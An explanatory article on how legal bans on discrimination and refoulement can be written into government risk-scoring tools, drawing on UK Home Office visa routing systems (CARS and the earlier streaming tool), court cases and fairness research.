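# How legal prohibitions are written into automated state risk-scoring systems

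## What the law forbids and how states score people

A risk-scoring system is a set of rules or a statistical model that sorts people by estimated risk so that officials treat them differently. Governments use these systems on visa applicants, air passengers, migrants they might detain and welfare claimants. Some are machine-learning models with weights learned from past records, and others are lists of conditions written by civil servants.

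The law binds a government whichever kind of scoring system it uses. The two prohibitions that matter most here are the ban on discrimination and the ban on sending a person to a place where they face persecution, torture or similar harm, which lawyers call non-refoulement. For a scoring system to comply with either ban, someone has to translate that ban into fields on a form, lists of countries, cut-off numbers and instructions to staff.

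### One application, from form to decision

Suppose a teacher who has never been to the UK applies for a visa to spend two weeks with her sister in Leeds. Her form gives the system's inputs, which are her nationality, address, job, income, earlier travel and the cost of the trip. A clerk loads them into a casework database. Neal (2023), the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration at the time, reported in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that clerks still typed some answers into the routing tool by hand, converting foreign incomes into pounds as they went. Their target was 50 or 70 applications a day, depending on the office.

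*Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023) is guidance for visit-visa staff from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. CARS(V) is a set of rules and uses no machine learning. The Home Office says it sorts applications by "complexity", but its criteria include risk in the ordinary sense.

The tool first compares the form with a table of risk profiles, which are combinations of traits that the Home Office has linked to "immigration harm". One example in the guidance is first-time travellers of a listed nationality who live in their own country and work for one particular employer, a group that intelligence staff have found submitting forged bank statements. The tool also checks for telephone numbers and email addresses from earlier frauds. A match sends the application to the more senior of two grades of official, often after extra checks such as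 an interview or a call to a bank. If nothing matches, the tool looks for a single strong sign of high or low risk. A declared criminal record sends the application to the senior grade, and a history of compliant travel to the UK sends it to the junior one.

The teacher has neither, so the tool in effect scores her by counting how many of nine favourable attributes she has. The threshold is three, and at least one of the three must come from a group that officials can verify from objective evidence or the government's own data.

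The Home Office keeps the nine attributes secret. The August 2020 version had four, which Neal lists: recent travel to the UK or Ireland or residence in Europe, a trip costing no more than a tenth of annual income, two years in work (the applicant's own or a sponsor's), and a stay of under a month. Applicants needed to meet only three. The teacher would have passed on cost, work and length of stay. Under the 2023 rules, the same facts might not be enough if they all rest on documents that she or her employer supplies.

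The track determines whether a junior or senior official handles the application. A junior official may grant the visa but must pass doubtful cases to a senior official, who may grant or refuse it. Neal found daily targets of 40 to 50 applications for the junior grade and 25 for the senior, so a "complex" applicant gets roughly twice the attention but also waits longer. As the first layer of review, either official must judge the application on its merits and ignore its track. Managers or colleagues are then supposed to re-examine a tenth of decisions, and staff check whether a random sample of at least a tenth of the people who received visas kept to the terms. That last check can't cover people who were refused, so the records don't show how many of them would have gone home on time.

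A scoring system also has a target, which is the recorded event that it treats as the risk. In a machine-learning model, the target is a column in the training data. In CARS(V), it is found in the statistics that officials use to justify the profiles, and is usually a later asylum claim, a past refusal or a forged document. The Home Office has since issued guidance on similar routing for refugee family reunion, *Complexity application routing solution* (2025), and for marriage and family visas, *Complexity application routing solution (family migration) (CARS(FM)) (accessible)* (2025).

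### Discrimination

British law explicitly bars anyone who provides a service to the public from discriminating, and deciding a visa application counts as a service. Neal's summary of the law lists nine protected traits. Race, religion or belief, sex and age matter most for visa work. The others are disability, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership.

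Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A rule that sends all applicants of one nationality for extra checks does this explicitly. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. To be justified, the rule must be a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination usually cannot be justified this way, though in Britain direct age discrimination can be. Tobler, who teaches European law at the University of Basel, notes that in EU law too, the available justifications may depend on the type of discrimination.

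Deleting a protected trait from a system's inputs removes the most obvious form of direct discrimination but may do little about indirect discrimination, because permitted inputs can carry information about the trait and so act as proxies for it. Neal found that many CARS profiles used information about an applicant's location, which can closely track religion, nationality or ethnic origin, and saw "significant potential" for indirect discrimination in that.

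Nationality is a difficult case because immigration law has to use it to decide who needs a visa, and legal systems differ on whether it belongs with race. British law includes nationality in its definition of "race", along with colour and ethnic or national origins, while the EU's Racial Equality Directive leaves it out. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights and Council of Europe's *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* (2018) notes, in the section *Race, ethnicity, colour and membership of a national minority*, that the EU's Court of Justice has described ethnicity as resting partly on common nationality. A rule about passports can therefore also be a rule about ethnic origin. Another section, *Nationality or national origin*, places the EU's ban on nationality discrimination within the free movement of persons, so the ban is of little use to a visa applicant from outside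 the Union.

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with 46 member states, prohibits discrimination based on national origin, but only in matters within the scope of its other rights. Within that scope, a state may treat people differently if it has an objective and reasonable justification. In *Koua Poirrez v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights required "very weighty reasons" for a difference in treatment based on nationality alone.

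Britain deals with the problem through an exception. Under Schedule 3 to the *Equality Act 2010*, the ban on discrimination in services does not apply to immigration officials acting under a minister's authorisation, so far as the discrimination concerns nationality or ethnic or national origins. The exception does not cover colour. The authorisation for visit visas uses a list of nationalities, chosen by how many nationals have claimed asylum in the UK or how often officials have refused them under the rules on false documents and deception. A profile may use nationality only for countries on the list, so the legal exception works as a lookup table that has to be kept up to date. Neal counted four updates between April 2021 and August 2022.

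Everything else has to pass the proportionality test. The Home Office writes an equality impact assessment for each profile. Neal's inspectors read ten and thought the quality generally very good, but wherever an assessment found indirect discrimination, the legitimate aim given was the integrity of the immigration system. Because that aim fits every profile, only proportionality can separate good profiles from bad ones. It depends on how many people the rule catches, how much worse it treats them and what it finds. British public bodies also have a general duty to have "due regard" to equality when they make policy, which requires them to consider equality properly and document it, but not to reach a particular result.

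### Non-refoulement

The older source is Article 33 of the 1951 Refugee Convention, which the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) reprints in *Convention and protocol relating to the status of refugees*. Its first paragraph forbids states to expel or return a refugee "in any manner whatsoever" to a territory where their life or freedom would be threatened because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion.

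The second paragraph has two exceptions. A refugee cannot claim the protection if there are reasonable grounds for regarding them as a danger to the security of the country they are in. Nor can a refugee who has been convicted by a final judgment of a particularly serious crime and is a danger to the community. A designer could easily leave out the last requirement, because a database can record a past conviction but someone still has to judge whether the refugee is a danger to the community.

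Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment, without exceptions. Its text does not mention removal, but in *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989) the European Court of Human Rights held that a state breaches Article 3 if it hands a person over despite substantial grounds for believing that they face a real risk of such treatment. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996) the court refused to weigh the danger a man posed to national security against the danger he faced on return. Article 3 also covers more people than Article 33 of the Refugee Convention, because the person need not be a refugee and the reason for the ill-treatment does not matter. Article 3 may therefore still bar the removal of someone who falls under an exception in Article 33.

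European governments have been pressing for a looser reading of the Convention. In May 2026 the Council of Europe's members adopted the Chişinău Declaration on the future of the human rights system. The declaration amended neither treaty, as Jha (2026) points out in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*.

A state cannot discharge this duty by category, partly because of what a refugee is. UNHCR's *Advisory Opinion on the Extraterritorial Application of Non-Refoulement Obligations*, issued in 2007, explains that a person is a refugee from the moment they meet the definition, and that recognition only declares this status. The state therefore must not return an asylum seeker until it has finally decided the claim. The definition requires a well-founded fear, which depends on what the person did, believes or belongs to, and who knows about it. UNHCR says the exceptions in Article 33 also require an individual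 finding. In 1983 the agency's Executive Committee, a body of member states, had already recommended that every asylum applicant get a complete personal interview with a fully qualified official.

Facts about groups still count as evidence. If a regime persecutes every member of a minority, an applicant may have to prove little more than membership. But a state cannot send someone back just because the average risk in the country of return is low. It must also examine that person's own case. Whether any of this helps people who have not yet left their home country is disputed.

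### Each person and the average

Legal prohibitions are difficult to write into scoring systems mostly because a prohibition protects each person, while a score describes a group and the people who run it judge it by averages, such as how many frauds it finds per hundred checks.

For example, in one of Neal's case studies, a CARS profile covered all applicants of one nationality who asked for a six-month visit visa at a particular application centre. The Home Office justified the profile on the grounds that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. If the profile was meant to predict asylum claims, about 94% of the people it flagged were false positives. The profile required no specific checks and only sent applications to the senior grade, which could mean a longer wait. Of the applications that the Home Office received worldwide on 1 November 2022, 48% of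 those on the complex track took longer than the 15-working-day standard, against about 7% on the other track, although all applicants had paid the same standard fee.

The Home Office replied that the minister's authorisation permits closer scrutiny, and that a senior official's attention counts as closer scrutiny. There is a reasonable argument for this. If the rate among other applicants were half a percent, the group would be twelve times as likely to produce a claim, and checking it more closely would be a sensible use of staff. The case study gives no comparison rate, so the argument is hard to judge. Extra checks on routed applications did turn up 80 to 100 forgeries in one week at the Croydon office. But this evidence is about the group as a whole. The 94 who made no claim were still treated differently, and whether the law allows that depends on the trait that singled them out, the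 burden on them and the reason for it.

Averages are even less useful for non-refoulement. A removal process that decides 999 out of 1,000 cases correctly still breaches Article 3 in the remaining case, and the correct decisions do not offset that breach.

The 6% figure raises another problem. Home Office staff log an asylum claim made after arrival as an "adverse" outcome, and the criteria for the nationality list, as Neal describes them, count claims without separating those that succeed from those that fail. Article 33 protects people with good claims, so a target chosen to defend the visa rules counts as harm claims that the refugee rules exist to allow.

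### Specification failure

A specification failure occurs when a system follows its instructions, but those instructions do not match what the law requires. The broad profile above may be an example. The tool applied the three criteria as written, but criteria that broad may not have been a proportionate way to deal with the risk. Neal did not find the profile unlawful, and concluded that CARS as a whole appeared to comply with equality law, but wanted narrower criteria.

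A coding or data error is different, because it stops the system from doing what its designers intended. CARS searched forms for place names, which applicants spell in many ways, especially when they transliterate from another alphabet. One profile covered everybody born in a region of tens of thousands of square kilometres. Inspectors doubted that anyone had entered every village in it, and the tool would miss people born in any village left out. Clerks also made typing mistakes, often enough that one decision-maker professed "no faith" in the tool's output.

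An official's bias arises outside the system. At one office, staff had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, a practice that no change to the tool's code would have stopped. The official table of checks did not require these referrals, and inspectors could find no clear legal basis for them.

Coding errors and specification failures need different remedies and different tests. Neal's inspectors sampled 100 applications and judged that CARS had routed 99 correctly, although three of those should later have moved to the other track. That is a good result for the code, but it doesn't show whether the rules were lawful, because "correctly" here means "according to the rules". Finding a specification failure requires comparing the rules with the law, which is possible only if the written rules are the ones in use. In this case the two did not fully match. The published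 policy gave credit for travel in the past five years, while the tool used seven to allow for the pandemic, and a rule that fast-tracked one age group worldwide was missing from the policy.

It is also less clear who must fix a mismatch between the rules and the law than who must fix faulty code. Haitsma (2025), in *From Risk Regulation to Risk Governance*, writes that human rights law, the EU's data protection rules and its AI Act all oblige public bodies to deal with discrimination in profiling but leave them considerable room to decide how. Haitsma also warns that discriminatory outcomes rarely have one cause, because strict policy, biased algorithms, biased reviewers and weak remedies contribute to one another. The three kinds of fault can therefore turn into one another. For example, the criteria for the British list of nationalities include past refusals by officials. If some of those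 refusals were biased, the bias is now part of the specification, and even a fair-minded official who follows the list will perpetuate it.

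## Where a prohibition can be written into a scoring system

A designer can write a legal prohibition into five parts of a scoring system: the target, the permitted inputs, the training objective, the threshold and the rules for officials who review the output. A hand-written rule set such as CARS(V) has no training objective, but staff make similar trade-offs when they pick its profiles. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, concludes that most of its findings on trained models also apply to hand-written rules.

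### The target

A designer sets the target by choosing a database column, such as "previous refusal". Under equality law, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group needs a legitimate aim, and Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, treat the choice of target as closely tied to that aim. Preventing overstays would probably count as a legitimate aim. But no database lists everyone who overstayed, only the people whom officials caught or suspected strongly enough to refuse.

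Incomplete records do the most damage when they are less complete for one group than for another. Suppose 5% of visitors from each of two countries overstay, and officials detect 60% of the cases from one country and 20% from the other. The records then show rates of 3% and 1%. A model trained on them will rate visitors from the first country as three times as risky, and it will look accurate in any test that uses the same records.

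Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this label bias in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In their American example, police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor drug offences, so a model that predicts arrests overstates the risk for black people. Developers often respond by predicting arrests for violent crime, where they think the records are less skewed. The designer of a visa scoring system could likewise use exit records instead of past refusals, because exit records depend less on an official's opinion. To measure the remaining error, the agency would have to check a random sample of people, including those it considers safe.

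### The permitted inputs

The simplest way to write a ban on discrimination into a system is to delete the protected trait from its inputs. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's formal statement, the decision must be the same, $d(x) = d(x')$, whenever $x$ and $x'$ describe two people who differ only in protected traits. An auditor can check this by reading the code.

The condition does not prevent the use of proxies. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 benefit claimants belong to an ethnic minority, and 1,500 of them live in one district with 500 other claimants. A rule to investigate everyone in that district does not use ethnicity, but it reaches 75% of the minority and about 6% of everybody else. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if ethnicity correlates with the recorded target and the designer removes ethnicity from the inputs, training will tend to shift weight onto the district.

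The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for testing risk profiles, *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025), lists postcode, language, income level and vocational schooling as known proxies for race and nationality. An agency that uses one of them has made an indirect distinction and must justify it. An advisory board for the EU's travel authorisation system has also named proxies.

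Deleting every proxy for a protected trait is not realistic, because nearly every useful input correlates with some protected trait. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest asking whether an input has a plausible causal link to the target. A postcode is a good input for flood insurance because it carries information about rivers and elevation. In a university application, it has no such link to merit and probably stands in for race or social class.

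Some proxies are so close that courts treat them as the trait itself. British courts have held that pregnancy is an exact proxy for sex, as was the state retirement age when it differed between men and women. A system that uses such an input can discriminate directly even if it has no field for sex. Country of birth does not meet this standard for ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case about extra identity checks on a borrower born outside the EU, the Court of Justice held that one country of birth does not establish one ethnic origin. It also required evidence that the rule disadvantaged a particular ethnic group. The Dutch institute does not require that evidence for indirect discrimination, so the same input may need a justification under its framework but not under the court's reasoning.

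Deleting a protected trait can also make a score less accurate for the group the deletion is meant to protect. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. A British designer who did the same would give a man a worse score than a woman with the same record because of his sex. That looks like direct discrimination, which generally cannot be justified in law. Sargeant and Magnusson think a model may lawfully use a protected trait if nobody is treated less favourably as a result, but they found no British guidance on the point.

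The agency also needs the trait to test its system, because nobody can check whether the system flags one ethnic group more often than another without knowing the ethnicity of the people in it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, point out that European statistics on ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation are often missing, partly because data protection law discourages collecting them. Claimants also have difficulty getting the data they need. In two cases the Court of Justice held that an organisation did not have to release other people's data to someone trying to prove discrimination. An agency can still test its system if it keeps the trait in a separate file that only its testers may open, and British law can allow the use of personal characteristics for monitoring equality. Deleting the trait everywhere protects privacy, but the agency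 then cannot answer when a court asks whether its system flags one group more often than another.

### The training objective

Training is a search for the settings that make a number, the loss, as small as possible. Write $L$ for the loss, such as the number of overstayers a model misses, and $V$ for the size of a violation, such as the gap in flag rates between two ethnic groups. A designer can combine them by adding a penalty:

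$$\text{minimise } L + \lambda V$$

or by setting a limit:

$$\text{minimise } L \text{ subject to } V \le \varepsilon$$

or by striking the unlawful actions $U$ from the set $A$ of everything the system could do, before the search starts:

$$\text{minimise } L \text{ over } A \setminus U$$

The penalty is popular because it is easy to program, but it allows a model to violate the prohibition if it catches enough additional people. Suppose an agency can choose between two models, and the law allows a gap of at most two percentage points. The cautious model misses 500 overstayers a year and has a gap of one point. The aggressive model misses 380 and has a gap of six. With a penalty of 20 missed cases per point, the totals are 520 and 500, so the search selects the aggressive model, accepting a gap five points wider in exchange for 120 extra detections. Raising the penalty to 30 reverses the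 result, with totals of 530 and 560. But if a new data source then lets the aggressive model miss only 300, its total falls to 480 and it is selected again. A large enough gain in detections can outweigh any finite penalty. A fixed limit of two points would exclude the aggressive model regardless of how many people it catches.

A correct weight may also not exist. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$, where the loss is about 0.87. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. This curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. If $c$ is below 1, the lowest point is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, it is at $x = 0$, where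 the limit is met but the loss is the worst possible. At exactly 1 the two ends tie, so no value of $c$ gives $\pi/6$. For simpler, convex problems a suitable weight does exist, but designers rarely know it in advance.

Ramirez and colleagues prefer methods that target the limit directly. The method they demonstrate raises the penalty's weight during training while the model violates the limit and lowers it when the model meets the limit with a margin. They tested it on a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed penalties they tested produced an average of 70%, but the adjustable weight did so across a broad range of settings.

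Their argument about accountability matters more for public bodies. An auditor can check a limit of two points, a claimant can contest it, and anyone who raises it to four has visibly relaxed the rule. Lowering a penalty from 30 to 20 also relaxes the rule, "yet can pass for hyperparameter tuning", the routine adjustment of a model's technical settings. Amsterdam faced choices of this kind when it corrected a trained welfare fraud model for bias.

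Limits also have weaknesses. A model can stay within a limit on its training data but exceed it on next year's applicants. A limit on an average still permits individual breaches, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits.

An absolute ban can be properly written into a scoring system only by making the unlawful actions unavailable, which requires software that can recognise them. Sometimes that is easy. The Dutch framework always bars race as an explicit criterion in a risk profile, and it lists what counts, including skin colour, migration background and a name that does not sound Western. A program can reject any profile that contains an item on that list. A ban on returning people to torture is harder to write in, because no database field records that a particular man will be tortured if he returns. The designer can only block a more procedural action, such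 as removing him from the country before an official has decided whether he is at risk.

### The threshold

Once a model produces a probability, someone has to decide how high it must be before officials act. The standard method, stated in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost.

Let $r$ be the probability that a person is a true case, $c_{FP}$ the cost of flagging someone who is not, and $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing someone who is. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging has an expected cost of $(1-r)\,c_{FP}$ and not flagging has an expected cost of $r\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

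$$(1-r)\,c_{FP} \le r\,c_{FN}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is 1/(1+9), or 10%. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a longer formula that also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

The formula is most revealing when run backwards, from a threshold to the ratio of harms it implies. About 6% of the people who matched the broad British visa profile later claimed asylum. Weighing the two kinds of error justifies flagging at 6% only if missing one such claim is at least 94/6, or about 16, times as bad as sending one harmless applicant down the slower track. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates for criminal justice in which missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and upwards of 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The visa profile therefore implies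 a ratio at the high end of those proposed for crime. Many agencies may never choose a ratio. If a unit can check only 500 files a week, the 500th-highest score sets the threshold, and the implied ratio changes with staffing.

Giving a legal wrong a numerical weight in this way is at least related to the law on indirect discrimination, since proportionality involves weighing burdens against benefits. But a court also asks whether the agency could have reached its aim by a less harmful route, and it cannot answer that from any value of $c_{FP}$. The formula also assumes that a false positive harms everyone equally, although a three-week delay can do more harm to someone visiting a dying parent than to a tourist.

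The formula does not suit the ban on return to torture, because the test from *Soering* concerns only the danger to the man himself, while the formula also counts the harm of letting him stay. Suppose a designer gives wrongly removing a man a weight of 999 and wrongly letting him stay a weight of 1. The system would recommend removal only if it were at least 99.9% sure that he would be safe. If the security service then reports that he is dangerous and the designer raises the second weight to 100, the threshold drops to 999/1,099, about 91%, and the system would accept a 9% chance of torture. The European Court of Human Rights refused to do this weighing in *Chahal*. Making the first weight infinite would raise the threshold to 100%, so the system could never recommend removing anyone, which the law does not require.

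### Fairness measures and base rates

Computer scientists have proposed many numerical tests of whether a threshold treats groups fairly. Three of them cover most of the argument.

Equal flag rates mean that the system flags the same share of each group. Equal false positive rates mean that it flags the same share of the people in each group who are not true cases. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same frequency of true cases in every group. For example, among people who score seven, the same share of each origin group overstays. If the system's only output is "flag" or "no flag", calibration implies that the share of flags that are right, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is the same in each group.

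The measures conflict when base rates differ, for reasons of arithmetic. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, and let FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of true cases that the system misses. It correctly flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ people. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

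$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The table applies this to two groups of 10,000 people, with a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 2% |
| True cases | 1,000 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 600 | 120 |
| Other people flagged | 600 | 120 |
| Flag rate | 12% | 2.4% |
| False positive rate | 600 / 9,000 = 6.7% | 120 / 9,800 = 1.2% |

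A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system misses the same share of true cases in each. But an innocent member of group A is more than five times as likely to be checked as an innocent member of group B.

Fixing one disparity between the groups creates another problem. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 1.2% with the same PPV would mean missing 89% of the true cases in that group. Equalising flag rates at 7.2% would mean flagging 720 people in group B, which has only 200 true cases, so at least 520 of those flags would be wrong. Only perfect prediction or equal base rates would remove the conflict.

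ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk COMPAS score. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal positive predictive values (the share of high-scoring defendants who reoffend) could not also have equal error rates.

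A designer who requires equal false positive rates will usually need different thresholds for different groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that this requirement necessarily means a relatively lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate. Some members of that group will then face a check while members of the other group with the same estimated risk do not. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that the most useful rules satisfying the common fairness constraints need race-specific thresholds. A British agency that adopted such a rule to pass a racial fairness test would be treating some people worse because of their race.

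Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as well as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. This is a sensible default if the target is sound. If group A's 10% is partly due to officials checking group A more closely, a single threshold carries that bias into the decisions.

Calibration is a weak safeguard for another reason. A bank can score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If people of different races default at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in poor areas.

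None of the three measures is equivalent to the legal rule. A system can satisfy equal flag rates by using ethnicity openly, which is direct discrimination. Equal flag rates do, however, come fairly close to the first question in an indirect discrimination case. Under the Dutch framework, everyone an agency could check is in a comparable situation, since nobody is yet under suspicion, and the question is whether the profile gives a group a higher chance of being checked than random sampling would. If groups A and B made up the whole population, random checks on the same scale would reach 7.2% of each, while the profile reaches 12% of group A. That difference is enough to require a justification, and whether the justification succeeds depends on the aim, the alternatives and the harm. Weerts likewise says that some measures partly overlap with the legal test, but none can replace a court's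 assessment of the context.

### Whether equality law can be automated

Wachter and colleagues argue that the design of EU equality law makes it hard to automate. The directives forbid putting a group at a "particular disadvantage" without saying how large a disadvantage that is, and the Court of Justice has mostly used phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". The percentages it has accepted do not establish a general threshold. In a Spanish social security case, the court found it enough that 80% of the people affected were women, and in two cases about part-time workers it accepted 87% and 87.9%. One of its advocates general thought 60% would probably be too low. A smaller disparity may be enough if it has persisted for years, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted lower figures where the people affected were Roma. A designer who wrote "80%" into a visa system would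 be applying a figure from a case about women in Spain to decisions about, for example, Somali students.

The choice of comparison group is just as open. The Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule at issue applied to all of Germany, but a German court accepted Bavarian figures for a rule about Bavarian civil servants. For a visa profile, the comparison group could be all applicants worldwide or those at the same application centre, and the choice may affect the size of the disparity. Courts can also find discrimination by common sense, without statistics.

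Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength of the law. They worry that a developer who has to choose one measure will fix it in code, making a decision that belongs to judges, and may well choose the measure that makes the system look best. They propose giving the court a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence. An analyst takes people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the purpose of their trip, and compares a group's share of those who lose out with its share of those who do not. The judge still decides what counts as relevant and whether the disparity is lawful.

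Sargeant and Magnusson reply that much of the legal reasoning can be formalised, even if the verdict cannot. They say a decision depends on a probability model and on the value the decision-maker attaches to each outcome, and a protected trait can influence the decision through either. They distinguish true differences in risk between groups, which may be legitimate, from differences in the model's error, for which the modeller is responsible. Their measure, conditional estimation parity, requires the average error to be the same across groups once legitimate factors are held constant.

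In a Finnish case, a bank refused a man credit for online purchases after scoring him by sex, first language, age and place of residence, without looking at his income. He would have received the credit had he been a woman. Finland's equality tribunal followed the steps a modeller would take. It accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, then examined the inputs one by one. It rejected residence because the bank had no evidence that the average for an area predicted an individual's ability to repay. It thought age might be acceptable for young people with little credit history.

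The case also shows the limits of the formal approach. The tribunal objected to assessing a person solely by models built from other people's behaviour, and that objection applies to any purely statistical score, however carefully its designers chose the inputs. Conditional estimation parity also refers to a true risk that nobody can observe. Sargeant and Magnusson write that courts "can operate as an oracle" on such questions, which concedes a good deal to the opposing view, since a designer cannot consult a court before each training run.

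The disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. The Dutch framework sets out the legal test as an ordered list of questions. A program could answer a few of them, such as whether race is an explicit criterion, but a person must judge whether a profile is proportionate "all things considered", which is also on the list. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), whose subtitle describes the law as "not a decision tree", adds that fairness measures rest on moral assumptions that their users often leave unstated. Even experts who measure the same thing may disagree. Haitsma notes that two Dutch systems, one for student grants and one for visas, were each audited twice, with different methods and different results.

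Recent research on making general-purpose AI systems obey the law has met the same difficulty. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes rewriting rules so that AI systems interpret them more consistently, while checking that the meaning has not drifted. Replacing "particular disadvantage" with "80%" would make interpretation much more consistent without preserving the meaning. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that a system following the spirit of a law must infer its purpose, which brings back the problem of specifying values that relying on law was supposed to avoid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) still lists the law's ambiguity, and how to get systems to obey both its letter and its spirit, as open questions. A scoring system is less able than a general-purpose AI system to infer a law's purpose. If its designer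 deletes the ethnicity field and keeps the postcode, it will keep following the letter of the instruction even where postcodes indicate ethnicity.

### Review and override

Officials have to make any judgement the designer cannot encode. The designer therefore also writes down which officials see a flagged file, whether they see the score and the reason for it, whether they may depart from the score, and what they must record.

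A legal requirement for human involvement can become a hard constraint fairly easily. Under the Dutch framework, nothing can justify fully automated risk profiling, and EU data protection law includes a right to human intervention. Software can enforce the presence of a person by refusing to close a case until a named official has entered a decision and reasons, but it cannot check whether the official thought about the case. At the British target of 25 decisions a day, a senior visa official has less than 20 minutes for each, and could satisfy the software in much less time by typing a standard sentence.

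Reviewers can also reintroduce a characteristic that the designer removed. Some American judges reportedly lower women's COMPAS scores mentally. The adjustment may be statistically correct, but it is a sex-based rule that nobody has written down or tested. The Dutch framework places an extra duty of care and a heavier burden of proof on agencies whose officials select people by their own judgement, because race can influence those choices without leaving evidence.

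An agency can at least measure whether its reviewers are independent of the score. In the example of groups A and B, half of all flags are wrong, so careful reviewers with good evidence should clear about half of the flagged files. If they confirm 95% of the flags, they are probably following the score. To find out, the agency has to record every override and check a sample of both confirmed and cleared files against what the people in them did.

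## The UK visa streaming tool, 2015 to 2020

Before CARS, the Home Office sorted visa applications with the streaming tool, which rated each one red, amber or green. The tool was in use from 2015 until August 2020, when the department withdrew it in response to a discrimination claim. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) gives the most detailed public account of how staff used it. Bolt was then chief inspector of borders and immigration, the post Neal later held.

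### How an application got its rating

The tool was a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a rating. It was a set of rules, and Bolt's description of it includes no machine learning. A clerk entered the application, and the tool rated it before the deciding official opened the file.

Green meant low risk, for example because the applicant had kept to the terms of earlier visas. Amber meant the evidence was thin or evenly balanced, so there was some potential for refusal. Red meant the applicant's circumstances appeared to make refusal more likely. Managers told Bolt they supplied the tool with data on known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions. But the definitions of amber and red both refer to refusal, so the tool was partly predicting what officials would decide.

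Small changes to the questions could have large effects. When someone in Croydon once temporarily deleted one question, applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber and needed extra checks. Offices abroad could adapt the tool to local conditions. The Istanbul office did this often, and its staff seemed to trust the ratings less than staff in Croydon did.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) describes a confidential list of nationalities in a document called the Equality Act Nationality Risk Assessment. Applicants with a listed nationality automatically got a red rating, regardless of their job, income or planned length of stay. Nationality could also count against applicants from unlisted countries, in combination with other facts. The Home Office confirmed that nationality was a factor but did not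 disclose how much weight it had. According to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, some universities and charities had stopped trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to the UK.

### What the rating changed

The table combines Bolt's figures for visit visas at Croydon in January and February 2017 with the office's daily benchmarks. The last column assumes a working day of 7.4 hours.

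| Rating | Applications | Refused | Decisions expected per day | Minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 | 6 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 | 13 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 | 18 |

An official was therefore expected to spend three times as long on a red application as on a green one. Amber and red applications also went through what the Home Office calls enrichment, which could mean verifying documents, telephoning an employer or interviewing the person the applicant planned to visit. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), a notice from barristers who acted against the Home Office, says that applicants with listed nationalities also waited longer for a decision.

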